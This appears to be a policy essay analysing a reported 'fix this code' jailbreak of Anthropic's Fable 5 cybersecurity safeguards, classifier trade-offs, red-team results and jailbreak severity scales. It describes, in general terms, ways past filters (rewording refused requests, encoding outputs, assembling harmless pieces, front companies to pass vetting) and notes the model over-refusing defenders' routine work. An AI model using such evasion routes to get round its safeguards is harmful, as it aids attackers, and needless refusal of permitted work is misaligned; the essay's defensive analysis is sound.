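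Defenders of vetting can reply that unless everyone gets an unguarded model, someone has to choose who does. Published criteria make the choice less arbitrary than it was in April, and applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also decides the second application. An independent appeal would answer more of the objection, and so would a promise to allied governments that they will not lose access suddenly.

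### Nationality and intent

In June Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so an order restricting foreigners' access led to a shutdown for everyone. The Cyber Verification Program would only partly solve this. It accepts a driver's licence as proof of identity, which doesn't establish citizenship, and approved organisations' own administrators add their users. If the government wanted to restrict Mythos by nationality again, Anthropic would need different checks.

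Intent is even harder to verify. A well-qualified penetration tester can still break into a system without permission, and Anthropic has only the applicant's confirmation that the owner of each system will authorise the test. The usual reply is that vetting can work without verifying intent, because people who have given their name and employer, and know that the company keeps their requests, have a lot to lose from misusing the model.

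That deters a consultant much more than a foreign intelligence service, which was the threat Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named when he imposed the controls. Such a service could set up a front company. Anthropic asks a small testing firm without formal accreditation for, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A patient state could arrange all of these. The US government may know things about such a company that Anthropic does not, but Anthropic promises a joint review with the government only for the Specialized tier. Red Team Access, without that promise, already allows its members to write exploits.

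## Whether the flaw can be fixed, and what a fix costs defenders

In June, Katie Moussouris judged that the behaviour in Amazon's report could not meaningfully be fixed. By the end of the month Anthropic had a fix, and the government accepted it. She and the company can both be right, because people call a flaw unfixable in at least three situations:

- The developer cannot block this particular technique.
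- The developer can block it, but only at a cost to legitimate users.
- The developer can block every technique it learns of, but cannot make the model proof against those it has never seen.

A developer that hosts its model can block almost any technique if it is willing to block legitimate uses too. Anthropic could have stopped "fix this code" on June 12 by having Fable 5 refuse to repair any code, but that would have ruined the model for programmers. So when people say that nobody can block a technique on a hosted model, they usually mean that blocking it would also block too much legitimate use. With an open-weight model, the claim can be literally true, because the developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

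Moussouris was talking about how a fix would hurt defenders. Anthropic admitted that no company's model can be fully proof against jailbreaks, but it was referring to techniques that nobody has found yet. Neither said that Fable 5 has a dangerous flaw that nobody can fix, though an official who hears both statements may conclude that it does.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in which the lack of a fix has a limited effect. The company may raise a jailbreak's rating if the technique exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have gets the lowest rating, with no further scoring.

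### The July classifier

The classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

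So Anthropic could block the technique. But the 99% figure covers only the technique as Amazon described it, not how well the classifier handles other wordings. A user who changes the wording may have a new technique, and Amazon's researchers found theirs by rewording a request that Fable 5 had refused.

Anthropic gave no number for the extra false positives in routine coding and debugging, and the safeguards were already strict. At the June launch, SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

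Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had warned of this. The company tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both quickly and safely. Its figure of under 5% of sessions is an average, so it is a poor guide to what defenders experience. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays may never trigger the cybersecurity classifier, while an analyst who works on vulnerabilities all day may trigger it every few minutes.

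Moussouris had warned that fixing "these so-called jailbreaks" would only slow down defenders, and in her July post for Luta Security she answered, "That is exactly what happened." She pointed out that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She also recalled that Anthropic's researchers had called an earlier classifier prototype too impractical to deploy, partly because it refused too many harmless queries. Like Alex Stamos, she expected the damage to spread to other American developers.

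Her June claim therefore held up fairly well. She was wrong if she meant that no classifier could stop the technique, but right, at least in July, if a "meaningful" fix must leave defenders no worse off.

She had also said that any attempt to fix the flaw would only weaken the model for defence, without making anyone safer. Anthropic's own account supports this, since the company maintains that the technique only got the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, blocking the technique gave almost no protection against attackers, and the main benefit was getting the model back on sale. For the public, the fix was worth the loss to defenders only if the technique was more dangerous than Anthropic says.

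### Moving the threshold

A classifier of this kind typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets the threshold above which requests are blocked. In cybersecurity, the scores of hostile and harmless requests overlap, because an attacker and a maintainer may send the same words. Any threshold will therefore let through some hostile requests or block some harmless ones, and usually both. Anthropic's safety margin amounts to a deliberately low threshold.

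Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hostile. At one setting, the classifier catches 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 990 hostile requests and 19,980 harmless ones. The table also shows a looser and a stricter setting. All the rates are invented.

| Setting | Hostile requests stopped | Hostile requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
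|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 900 | 100 | 1,998 |
| Middle (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2%) | 990 | 10 | 19,980 |
| Strict (catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 10%) | 999 | 1 | 99,900 |

At the middle setting, the classifier blocks only 2% of harmless requests, but hostile requests are so rare that more than 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A defender who complains that nearly every block is a mistake and a developer who says the classifier is 99% effective may both be describing the same system accurately.

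Each stricter setting also blocks more harmless requests for every additional hostile one it stops. Going from the loose setting to the middle one stops 90 more hostile requests and blocks 17,982 more harmless ones, or about 200 for each hostile request. Going from middle to strict stops only nine more hostile requests and blocks another 79,920 harmless ones, or 8,880 for each. The strict setting makes sense only if missing a hostile request does at least 8,880 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That could be true of a request that leads to an attack on a power grid, especially since a blocked Fable user still gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. It is hard to believe of a request to find a bug that a dozen other models would also find.

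A rate per request is also easy to confuse with a rate per session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of requests independently, about 64% of harmless 50-request sessions will include at least one block. To keep interrupted sessions below 5%, as Anthropic reported for Fable 5, the classifier could block only about one request in a thousand. The 2% in the example would therefore be very strict for a product that people use all day.

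A classifier that blocks 99% of requests may stop far fewer than 99% of attackers, because a blocked attacker can try again. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since the attacker learns from each refusal and Anthropic's monitoring may notice the pattern before an attempt succeeds. Developers usually publish only the percentage of requests blocked, not the percentage of attackers stopped.

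All of this describes one classifier with a movable threshold. A better classifier separates hostile requests from harmless ones more accurately, so the developer can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other. If the middle setting still caught 990 hostile requests but blocked only 0.8% of harmless ones, the number of harmless requests blocked would fall from 19,980 to 7,992. How much a fix hinders defenders over the years depends largely on whether developers can make such improvements.

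### Fewer blocks since the summer

The record since July is mostly encouraging for Anthropic, and the earliest improvement was in biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Most of the reduction was in everyday health and educational questions, which are probably the easiest to tell apart from weapons work. Queries about life sciences research and development still went to weaker models in September.

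The cybersecurity safeguards changed next, with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards were as robust as before. If the two reductions multiplied, only about 16% of the original blocks would remain, but this is a rough guess because the September figure covers one product and the November figure covers three.

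Part of the September reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities. In the same announcement, the company described the improvement both as 60% fewer interruptions and as 60% fewer false positives, which are different measures. When a company allows what it used to forbid, the number of blocks falls even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

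Some evidence suggests that the classifier also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new safeguards interrupted far less of the purely defensive programming that the rules already allowed, such as patching known vulnerabilities, than Fable 5's had. They also flagged every harmful request in the company's test set and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did.

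### A line that a classifier can see

Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity work changed. In the summer, the company sorted this work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counted as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find counted as low-risk. The classifiers were meant to block "high-uplift" searches, which turn up vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find.

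That line is sensible, but it is very hard to apply for a classifier that has to act on the request. Before the model has searched a program, nobody knows what vulnerabilities are in it, let alone which other models could have found them.

Fable 5.1 uses a distinction that is much easier to see. It will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but its safeguards still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Anthropic considers source code searches mostly defensive and binary searches mostly offensive, because a maintainer has the source code, while someone attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. The distinction fails for open-source software, where everyone has the source, and it blocks some honest people with good reason to examine a binary. But the classifier can apply it by checking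 what the user submitted, without guessing the user's intentions.

As a result, Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 permits most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June. When outside testers reported that they had got the new model to identify and patch a vulnerability, Anthropic answered that its policy allowed this. In some cases, the policy also allows the model to write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, as long as it doesn't produce a working exploit.

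Anthropic removed much of the flaw by no longer trying to block the behaviour, which is closer to what Moussouris had asked for than to a technical repair. The fall in false positives shows that a developer can loosen the rules for common defensive work and still restrict exploits fairly tightly, but not that Anthropic could have kept blocking the June technique with as few false positives.

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 still hinder defenders, blocking more defensive programming than those on Anthropic's less capable Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1's switches to Claude Opus 4.8 probably explain most of the gap. A loss of about five points is modest for programming in general, but penetration testers lose far more, because Fable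 5.1 sends nearly all of their work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The system card gives a reason to expect false positives to rise again. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. If each new model needs a wider margin, the classifiers have to keep improving just to hold the number of false positives steady.

### How long it takes to break a model

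Blocking one technique does nothing about unreported ones. The usual way to estimate how many remain is to pay skilled people to look for them and record how long the search takes.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested AI safeguards for longer than most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-5, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team at the institute searched each for a universal jailbreak. It broke the older model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours. The team had found a universal jailbreak for every model it had tested.

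He credits the improvement to companies' efforts. In a competition his team helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, although some people had expected smarter models to recognise and refuse manipulation by themselves. The large gains came from companies that had invested in classifiers and special training, and only in the areas where they had invested. One model took about five hours to break on requests related to biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Different companies' newest models took between 30 minutes and five hours to break.

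In January 2026 Anthropic's defences did better still. CNAS reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. The advantage didn't last. In February the AI Security Institute developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. In June it broke Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single questions and answers, and within days for long tasks carried out step by step. Anthropic evidently did not count this as a universal jailbreak, since it wrote on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

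The similar times of seven hours for a model in one year and six hours for another in the next don't show that defences stood still, because the attackers had better tools the second time. Hours are also hard to compare between teams. The institute's specialists got further with Fable 5 in a few hours than the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had in more than 1,000. A long search that finds nothing may therefore mean only that the searchers lacked the right skills.

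The fullest recent results are for Fable 5.1. A company called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, all involving material that Anthropic's policy permits. One was the permitted patch, and the other ten were material such as fixes, tests and general explanations. Six of those ten led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

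Two other companies tested the same safeguards. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attack tool to ask the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The tool got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

These results make it unlikely that a casual user could turn Fable 5.1 into an attack tool, but a determined specialist still might. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Davies expects attackers to keep inventing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, and thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

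### Why the boundary is never perfect

Testers keep succeeding because a model learns only an approximate boundary between categories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* explains this with a model that tells cats from dogs. The model learns from examples that cats have pointed ears and slit pupils, while dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, but this approximation can put an unusual picture on the wrong side of the boundary. Developers can move the boundary by adding unusual pictures to the training data, but they can't collect every picture that anyone might make. A classifier that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones has the same weakness, and attackers deliberately look for the unusual cases.

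Researchers have tried to fix the flaw, with little success. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in the field who works at Anthropic, described the record as "over 9,000 papers in ten years" that "got nowhere".

Developers could instead remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that a jailbreak couldn't expose it. Existing methods leave some of that knowledge behind and make the model worse overall. In cybersecurity, they would also remove knowledge that defenders need, which is the same objection Moussouris raises.

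Developers therefore stack several imperfect defences. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through all five. But a request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next, especially if the company trained both on similar examples. In the worst case, where the same 10% of attacks defeats every layer, five layers are no better than one. Layers of different kinds, such as a classifier and a later search of the account's history, are more likely to fail independently than two classifiers are.

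### Two results on the limits of filtering

Glukhov, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that must judge text by its meaning cannot always be right, however well it is engineered.

Their argument starts from the fact that a model's answer may be a computer program. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when run, and mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can determine this correctly for every program. A capable model can also follow an instruction to write its answer in a form that the user can decode but the filter cannot. And a user can combine individually acceptable answers into something harmful, so a filter that classifies every answer correctly may still fail to prevent the harm. The Trajectory Labs results look rather like this last case.

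These results rest on demanding assumptions. The filter has to be right every time, the model has to follow the user's instructions without refusing on its own, and the user needs enough skill to decode or assemble the pieces. Part of the argument also doesn't apply if the developer blocks whatever the filter can't interpret, and blocking everything would miss no attacks. The results therefore show that no filter can bring both missed misuse and false positives to zero, but developers can still trade one against the other. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use that field's methods instead of waiting for a perfect filter.

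*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, a hostile user can easily write requests that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. An efficient filter here is one with limited computing power. This limit is realistic because a filter that reads every request has to be much faster and cheaper to run than the model it protects. Roughly, the user hides the real request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter does not. The paper also describes a setting in which no efficient filter can screen the model's answers.

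The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are as hard to solve as experts believe. They show only that such models exist, not that Fable 5 is one of them or that anyone could exploit the weakness in practice. A developer could again refuse every request that looks like a puzzle, but that would also mean refusing some people who send encoded data for ordinary reasons.

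Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that the model needs judgement of its own. Their conclusion only partly applies to Anthropic's current design. According to the Anthropic system card, a small detector called a probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works on a request. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate classifier model. Because the probe reads these activations, it may detect information that an outside filter would miss. This gives some hope that such a system can do better than the theorem's filters, though nobody has proved that it must.

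Both results are about deciding whether a piece of text is dangerous, so they don't apply to measures that don't depend on that decision, such as checking a customer's identity or limiting how much an unknown account can do in a day.

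## What the flaw gives an attacker who already has other tools

No filter stops every harmful request, so some jailbreak will always work on any public model. How much a particular jailbreak matters depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what their other tools allow.

### Measuring uplift

One way to express uplift is as the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(attack succeeds with the flaw and other tools) − P(attack succeeds with other tools alone)

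Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of breaking into a company with free software and ordinary chatbots, and an 11% chance if they can also get past Fable 5's safeguards. The flaw gives this beginner an uplift of ten percentage points. If the flaw only gets Fable 5 to do what the other chatbots would already do, the chance stays at 1% and the uplift is zero, however alarming Fable 5's answers look. Researchers can also measure uplift in time or money, because an attack that takes a day is more dangerous than one that takes a month, even if both succeed.

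An attacker's chance of succeeding without the model rises whenever a better tool becomes available, so the same flaw can help attackers a great deal one year and not at all two years later. A measurement of uplift therefore applies only to the date it was made, and a competitor's next release can make it obsolete.

Uplift also differs between attackers. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that Mythos is far more dangerous than the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that a hostile state with hundreds of hacking experts would gain much less from using Mythos instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls because of foreign military intelligence services, which would gain the least per attempt if this argument is right. Their smaller gain could still matter more. If a state's attack does a hundred times as much damage as an amateur's,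 one percentage point of uplift for the state adds as much expected damage as a hundred points for the amateur.

Someone also has to decide which other tools count. The UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so a specialist might reasonably count GPT-5.5 without safeguards among the tools they already had, but a beginner could not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and suggested that companies might benefit from a common practice. A year later, the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about which baseline to use.

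### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also lists those three as able to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The most striking model on the list is Haiku 4.5, which mtslive points out was Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model and had been on sale since the previous October. If Haiku can write the demonstration, we can learn little from the task about what makes Fable 5 dangerous. Kimi K2.7, also on the list, has a Chinese developer, so even an order against every American model would not have kept the demonstration from China's intelligence services.

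Anthropic names Haiku only for the exploit demonstration, though, and does not say that Haiku could also find the vulnerabilities. Writing an exploit for a known vulnerability can be much easier than finding it.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it badly wanted to resume selling its product. Its post includes neither success rates nor the number of attempts each model had. A model that finds a vulnerability once in fifty attempts and a model that finds it every time could both count as able to identify it, but an attacker would much prefer the second.

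Some support comes from outside the company. Katie Moussouris says Amazon's researchers had given the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, so their experiment already included a weaker model. Amazon and the government also reviewed the evidence with Anthropic before the controls ended. Anyone with the report could repeat the comparison fairly cheaply, since it mostly involves models that were already on sale. CNAS proposes that the government do this routinely. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each newly reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry.

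An independent repeat would not fix the other weakness, that the vulnerabilities were already in the public catalogue or planted by the researchers. Anthropic's results show that Amazon's test was too easy to distinguish Fable 5 from Haiku, at least on the exploit. They do not show what Fable 5 would have done with the same wording and a harder program.

### The bear and the two fences

Critics of Anthropic can therefore accept its results and still object that the safeguards failed, even if the failure did no harm. Engineers investigate near misses for the same reason. When two airliners pass within fifty metres of each other and nobody is hurt, that is luck, and the same failure could kill people next time.

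Anthropic's answer is roughly that the model has two layers of safeguards, and that Amazon's researchers got past only the first. They reached the safety margin between the layers, but the second layer still blocked the dangerous abilities.

Whether it did depends on which ability the critic has in mind. A request to fix a program looks the same whether the program contains a textbook mistake or one that only Mythos could find, so if the classifiers allowed the first request, they might well have allowed the second. They also checked the model's answers, but a repair to an obscure vulnerability can look much like any other repair. That second check was probably better at stopping exploits, which are easier to recognise in an answer. mtslive adds that getting one question past a classifier is much easier than hiding a long autonomous attack of dozens of steps, the kind of task where Mythos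 is furthest ahead of other models.

Anthropic wrote in July that it would not want malicious actors to have a jailbreak that let Fable reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can find. The company and its critics therefore agree on what would make the flaw serious, but they disagree about whether "fix this code" gives attackers that ability.

### A test on unpatched software

In June, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could settle what the flaw gives an attacker who already has other tools. It would compare Fable, used with Amazon's technique, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on unpatched software. The software would have a vulnerability that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Mowshowitz says many suitable vulnerabilities exist.

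This design fixes the main defect in Anthropic's comparison, because the weaker models have already failed on the chosen vulnerability. It is also rather favorable to the critics, because any special capability the technique releases ought to appear on a vulnerability picked because only Mythos could exploit it.

A success would be hard to explain away, but a failure would be harder to interpret than Mowshowitz's "Either you find uplift, or you don't" suggests. If ten people tried the technique and all failed, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With thirty failures, the upper limit falls to about 10%, which might still be too high for a technique that thousands of people could try. The researchers would also want another group to use Mythos itself under the same conditions. If that group failed too, the participants were probably not skilled enough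 for the test to be informative.

Nobody appears to have published results from this test. One obstacle is that it requires a serious unpatched vulnerability, which researchers ought to report promptly to the maintainers. They could report it and then run the test on an isolated copy before the patch comes out. But few people outside Anthropic, the Glasswing partners and the government have both such vulnerabilities and permission to use Mythos on them.

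The closest published work is Trajectory Labs' testing of Fable 5.1, but it used publicly known vulnerabilities, and the published results include no comparison with similar people working without Fable. In four cases, a weaker model supplied the critical steps of an exploit. Measuring Fable's uplift in those cases would require knowing whether the weaker model could have completed the exploit without Fable.

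Fable users no longer need a trick to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the test would still be useful. A large uplift would count against both the June release and Anthropic's decision to allow such searches.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which makes uplift the first thing to assess. Its five levels are none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding up a jailbreak's scores on four axes gives its level.

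| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
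| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, or uplift, is what the flaw adds to the tools an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. Anthropic also considers how reliable the output is. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, an expert still has to work out which two, so the score should be lower.

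Capability gain concerns an attacker's skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns their skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that gives even experienced hackers something new, but works only for someone who has spent weeks learning to manipulate the model, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

The axes are not equal, because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. The jailbreak gets CJS-0 even if it is public, works every time and applies to every program in the world. Otherwise the total is a minimum. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

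- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.
- The jailbreak becomes materially more dangerous when an attacker combines it with another known weakness.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

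Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating depends on when it is made. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, software that many programs used to record their activity. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The vulnerability became public in December 2021, and security staff around the world spent weeks repairing their systems.

In three of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability, Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Anthropic rates these higher than the third because an attacker would have had a way into a huge number of computers that nobody knew to defend. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

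*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, which works on the website with the vulnerable search box, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

Scoring by date is useful for deciding what to do today, but it can mislead someone judging an earlier decision, because a jailbreak rated CJS-0 in December may have warranted a much higher rating in June. A low rating also means only that the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Log4Shell, for example, still endangers unpatched servers, even though a model that finds it no longer adds to the danger.

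### Scoring Amazon's technique

The following rating of "fix this code" on the scale is unofficial and not Anthropic's. If the company's comparison with weaker models is right and covers everything the technique can do, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops there and the technique gets CJS-0.

Now suppose instead that the technique also works on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. The capability gain is then well above zero, and the other axes count:

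- **Breadth** would be high, because people can ask for a repair of almost any program, whatever kind of vulnerability it contains.
- **Ease of weaponization** would be mixed. The wording takes no skill with language models, but Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts, and a real attack would take more work.
- **Discoverability** would have been fairly low on June 12, while Amazon's report was confidential, although its researchers had found the wording within days of the launch. Once Moussouris and the press had published the wording, it would get the full score.

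The technique therefore scores high on most of the axes that would make a jailbreak dangerous, and its rating depends almost entirely on the remaining one, capability gain. If the gain is zero, it is the least serious kind of jailbreak. If there is even a slight gain, its breadth and publicity count in full, and a large gain could put it near the top of the scale. Anthropic has measured this gain only on easy vulnerabilities.

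Officials who rated the technique in June could thus have given it very different ratings while agreeing on what Amazon's researchers did. Those who told FOX Business that the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities would have scored the capability gain near the top, while Anthropic would have scored it at or near zero. They would have learned from the scale which experiment to run, though it would not have settled their dispute.

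### Other scales and who does the scoring

CNAS had proposed four axes a few days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three resemble Anthropic's. "Universality" is how many prompts and subjects the jailbreak works for, "unlocks" covers how dangerous the released material is and whether people could already get it, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

The fourth, "depth", has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale. It measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single question and answer, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. This is a useful addition for a model like Fable 5, because an attacker whose jailbreak keeps working through a long task can leave much of the planning and execution to the model, which they would have to do themselves if they could get only single answers. Amazon's technique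 seems fairly shallow by this measure because it involves manual steps.

CNAS also covers more subjects than Anthropic's scale, which covers only hacking. The CNAS universality axis includes jailbreaks that work across unrelated fields, such as hacking and biological weapons. But CNAS doesn't assign points or have a rule that ends the assessment when a jailbreak unlocks nothing new, so assessors could decide for themselves how much weight to give a widely known but useless jailbreak.

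Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum made a third proposal in the autumn, a system that grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely follow Anthropic's. The new proposal comes from an industry body rather than a single company, but the body's members sell the models whose jailbreaks would be graded.

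Both Anthropic and the Forum used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a model. CVSS scores each software vulnerability from 0 to 10, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws warnings from its history. Organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores don't measure whether anyone is attacking a vulnerability or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on the scores.

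Anthropic's draft partly shares this weakness. Its four axes measure how easily attackers could use a jailbreak, but none records whether attackers are using it. Resilient Cyber also wants the rating to reflect what systems the model can access, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. That access matters less in the dispute over Fable 5, where the feared attacker uses their own account to attack someone else's computers.

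The newsletter also doubts the scale's credibility, because the companies that drafted it would be scoring their own products. It would prefer an independent organisation to run the scale, such as the security group OWASP, which has been developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Adam Gleave, who leads the nonprofit FAR.AI and tests models for several developers, has seen the problem himself. In AI Frontiers, he and his co-authors write that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and decide alone how quickly to respond. A company that can set the capability gain to zero can end the scoring of any jailbreak it finds inconvenient. It is reasonable to stop scoring when the gain is zero, but someone other than the developer should check that score.

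### What the lack of a fix adds

Moussouris judged that Amazon's technique could not meaningfully be fixed. The technique exploits a fundamental ability, since a model has to find a vulnerability in order to repair it. If the technique had otherwise rated CJS-3 on Anthropic's scale in June, the lack of a fix would have been a reason to raise it to CJS-4. That reason became much weaker at the end of the month, when Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique.

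If a flaw gives attackers no additional capability, the lack of a fix should make no difference. An unfixable flaw stays open longer, which prolongs any danger it adds, but this one adds none. Under the draft, scoring for such a jailbreak stops at CJS-0. The draft does not explicitly forbid assessors from raising the severity above that level, but it would be odd for them to do so.

A jailbreak that revealed a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell could be critical even if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak the same day, because attackers would keep what they had learned. The demand that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model made the model's availability depend on whether the flaw could be fixed. On this scale, officials would first have had to establish what the flaw gave attackers.

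A flaw that gives attackers nothing beyond their other tools today may still help them later. In every model that can program, finding vulnerabilities is linked to fixing them, so a technique that exploits this link may well work on a model's successors. If a successor can find vulnerabilities that no other tool can, the same technique gives attackers more than it did before, though this gain shrinks as competing tools improve. A developer that leaves such a flaw open because it is harmless therefore has to repeat the comparison with other tools for each new model, using vulnerabilities hard enough to reveal differences between the models.

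## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Uplift measures how much a model helps attackers, but defenders use the same model. A release can help attackers a good deal and still make computers safer if defenders fix vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploit them. When both sides automate the search for vulnerabilities, which side gains more depends largely on whether they find the same ones, how quickly defenders write and install fixes, and whether vulnerabilities ever become scarce.

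### A model of two searches

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program contains *N* vulnerabilities. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The defenders miss any given vulnerability with probability 1 − *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold

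zero-days = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities. If each side finds 10, the attacker holds nine zero-days on average, because the defenders have probably found mostly different ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker holds 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions, because a defending army leaves gaps along a border until it is large enough to fill them.

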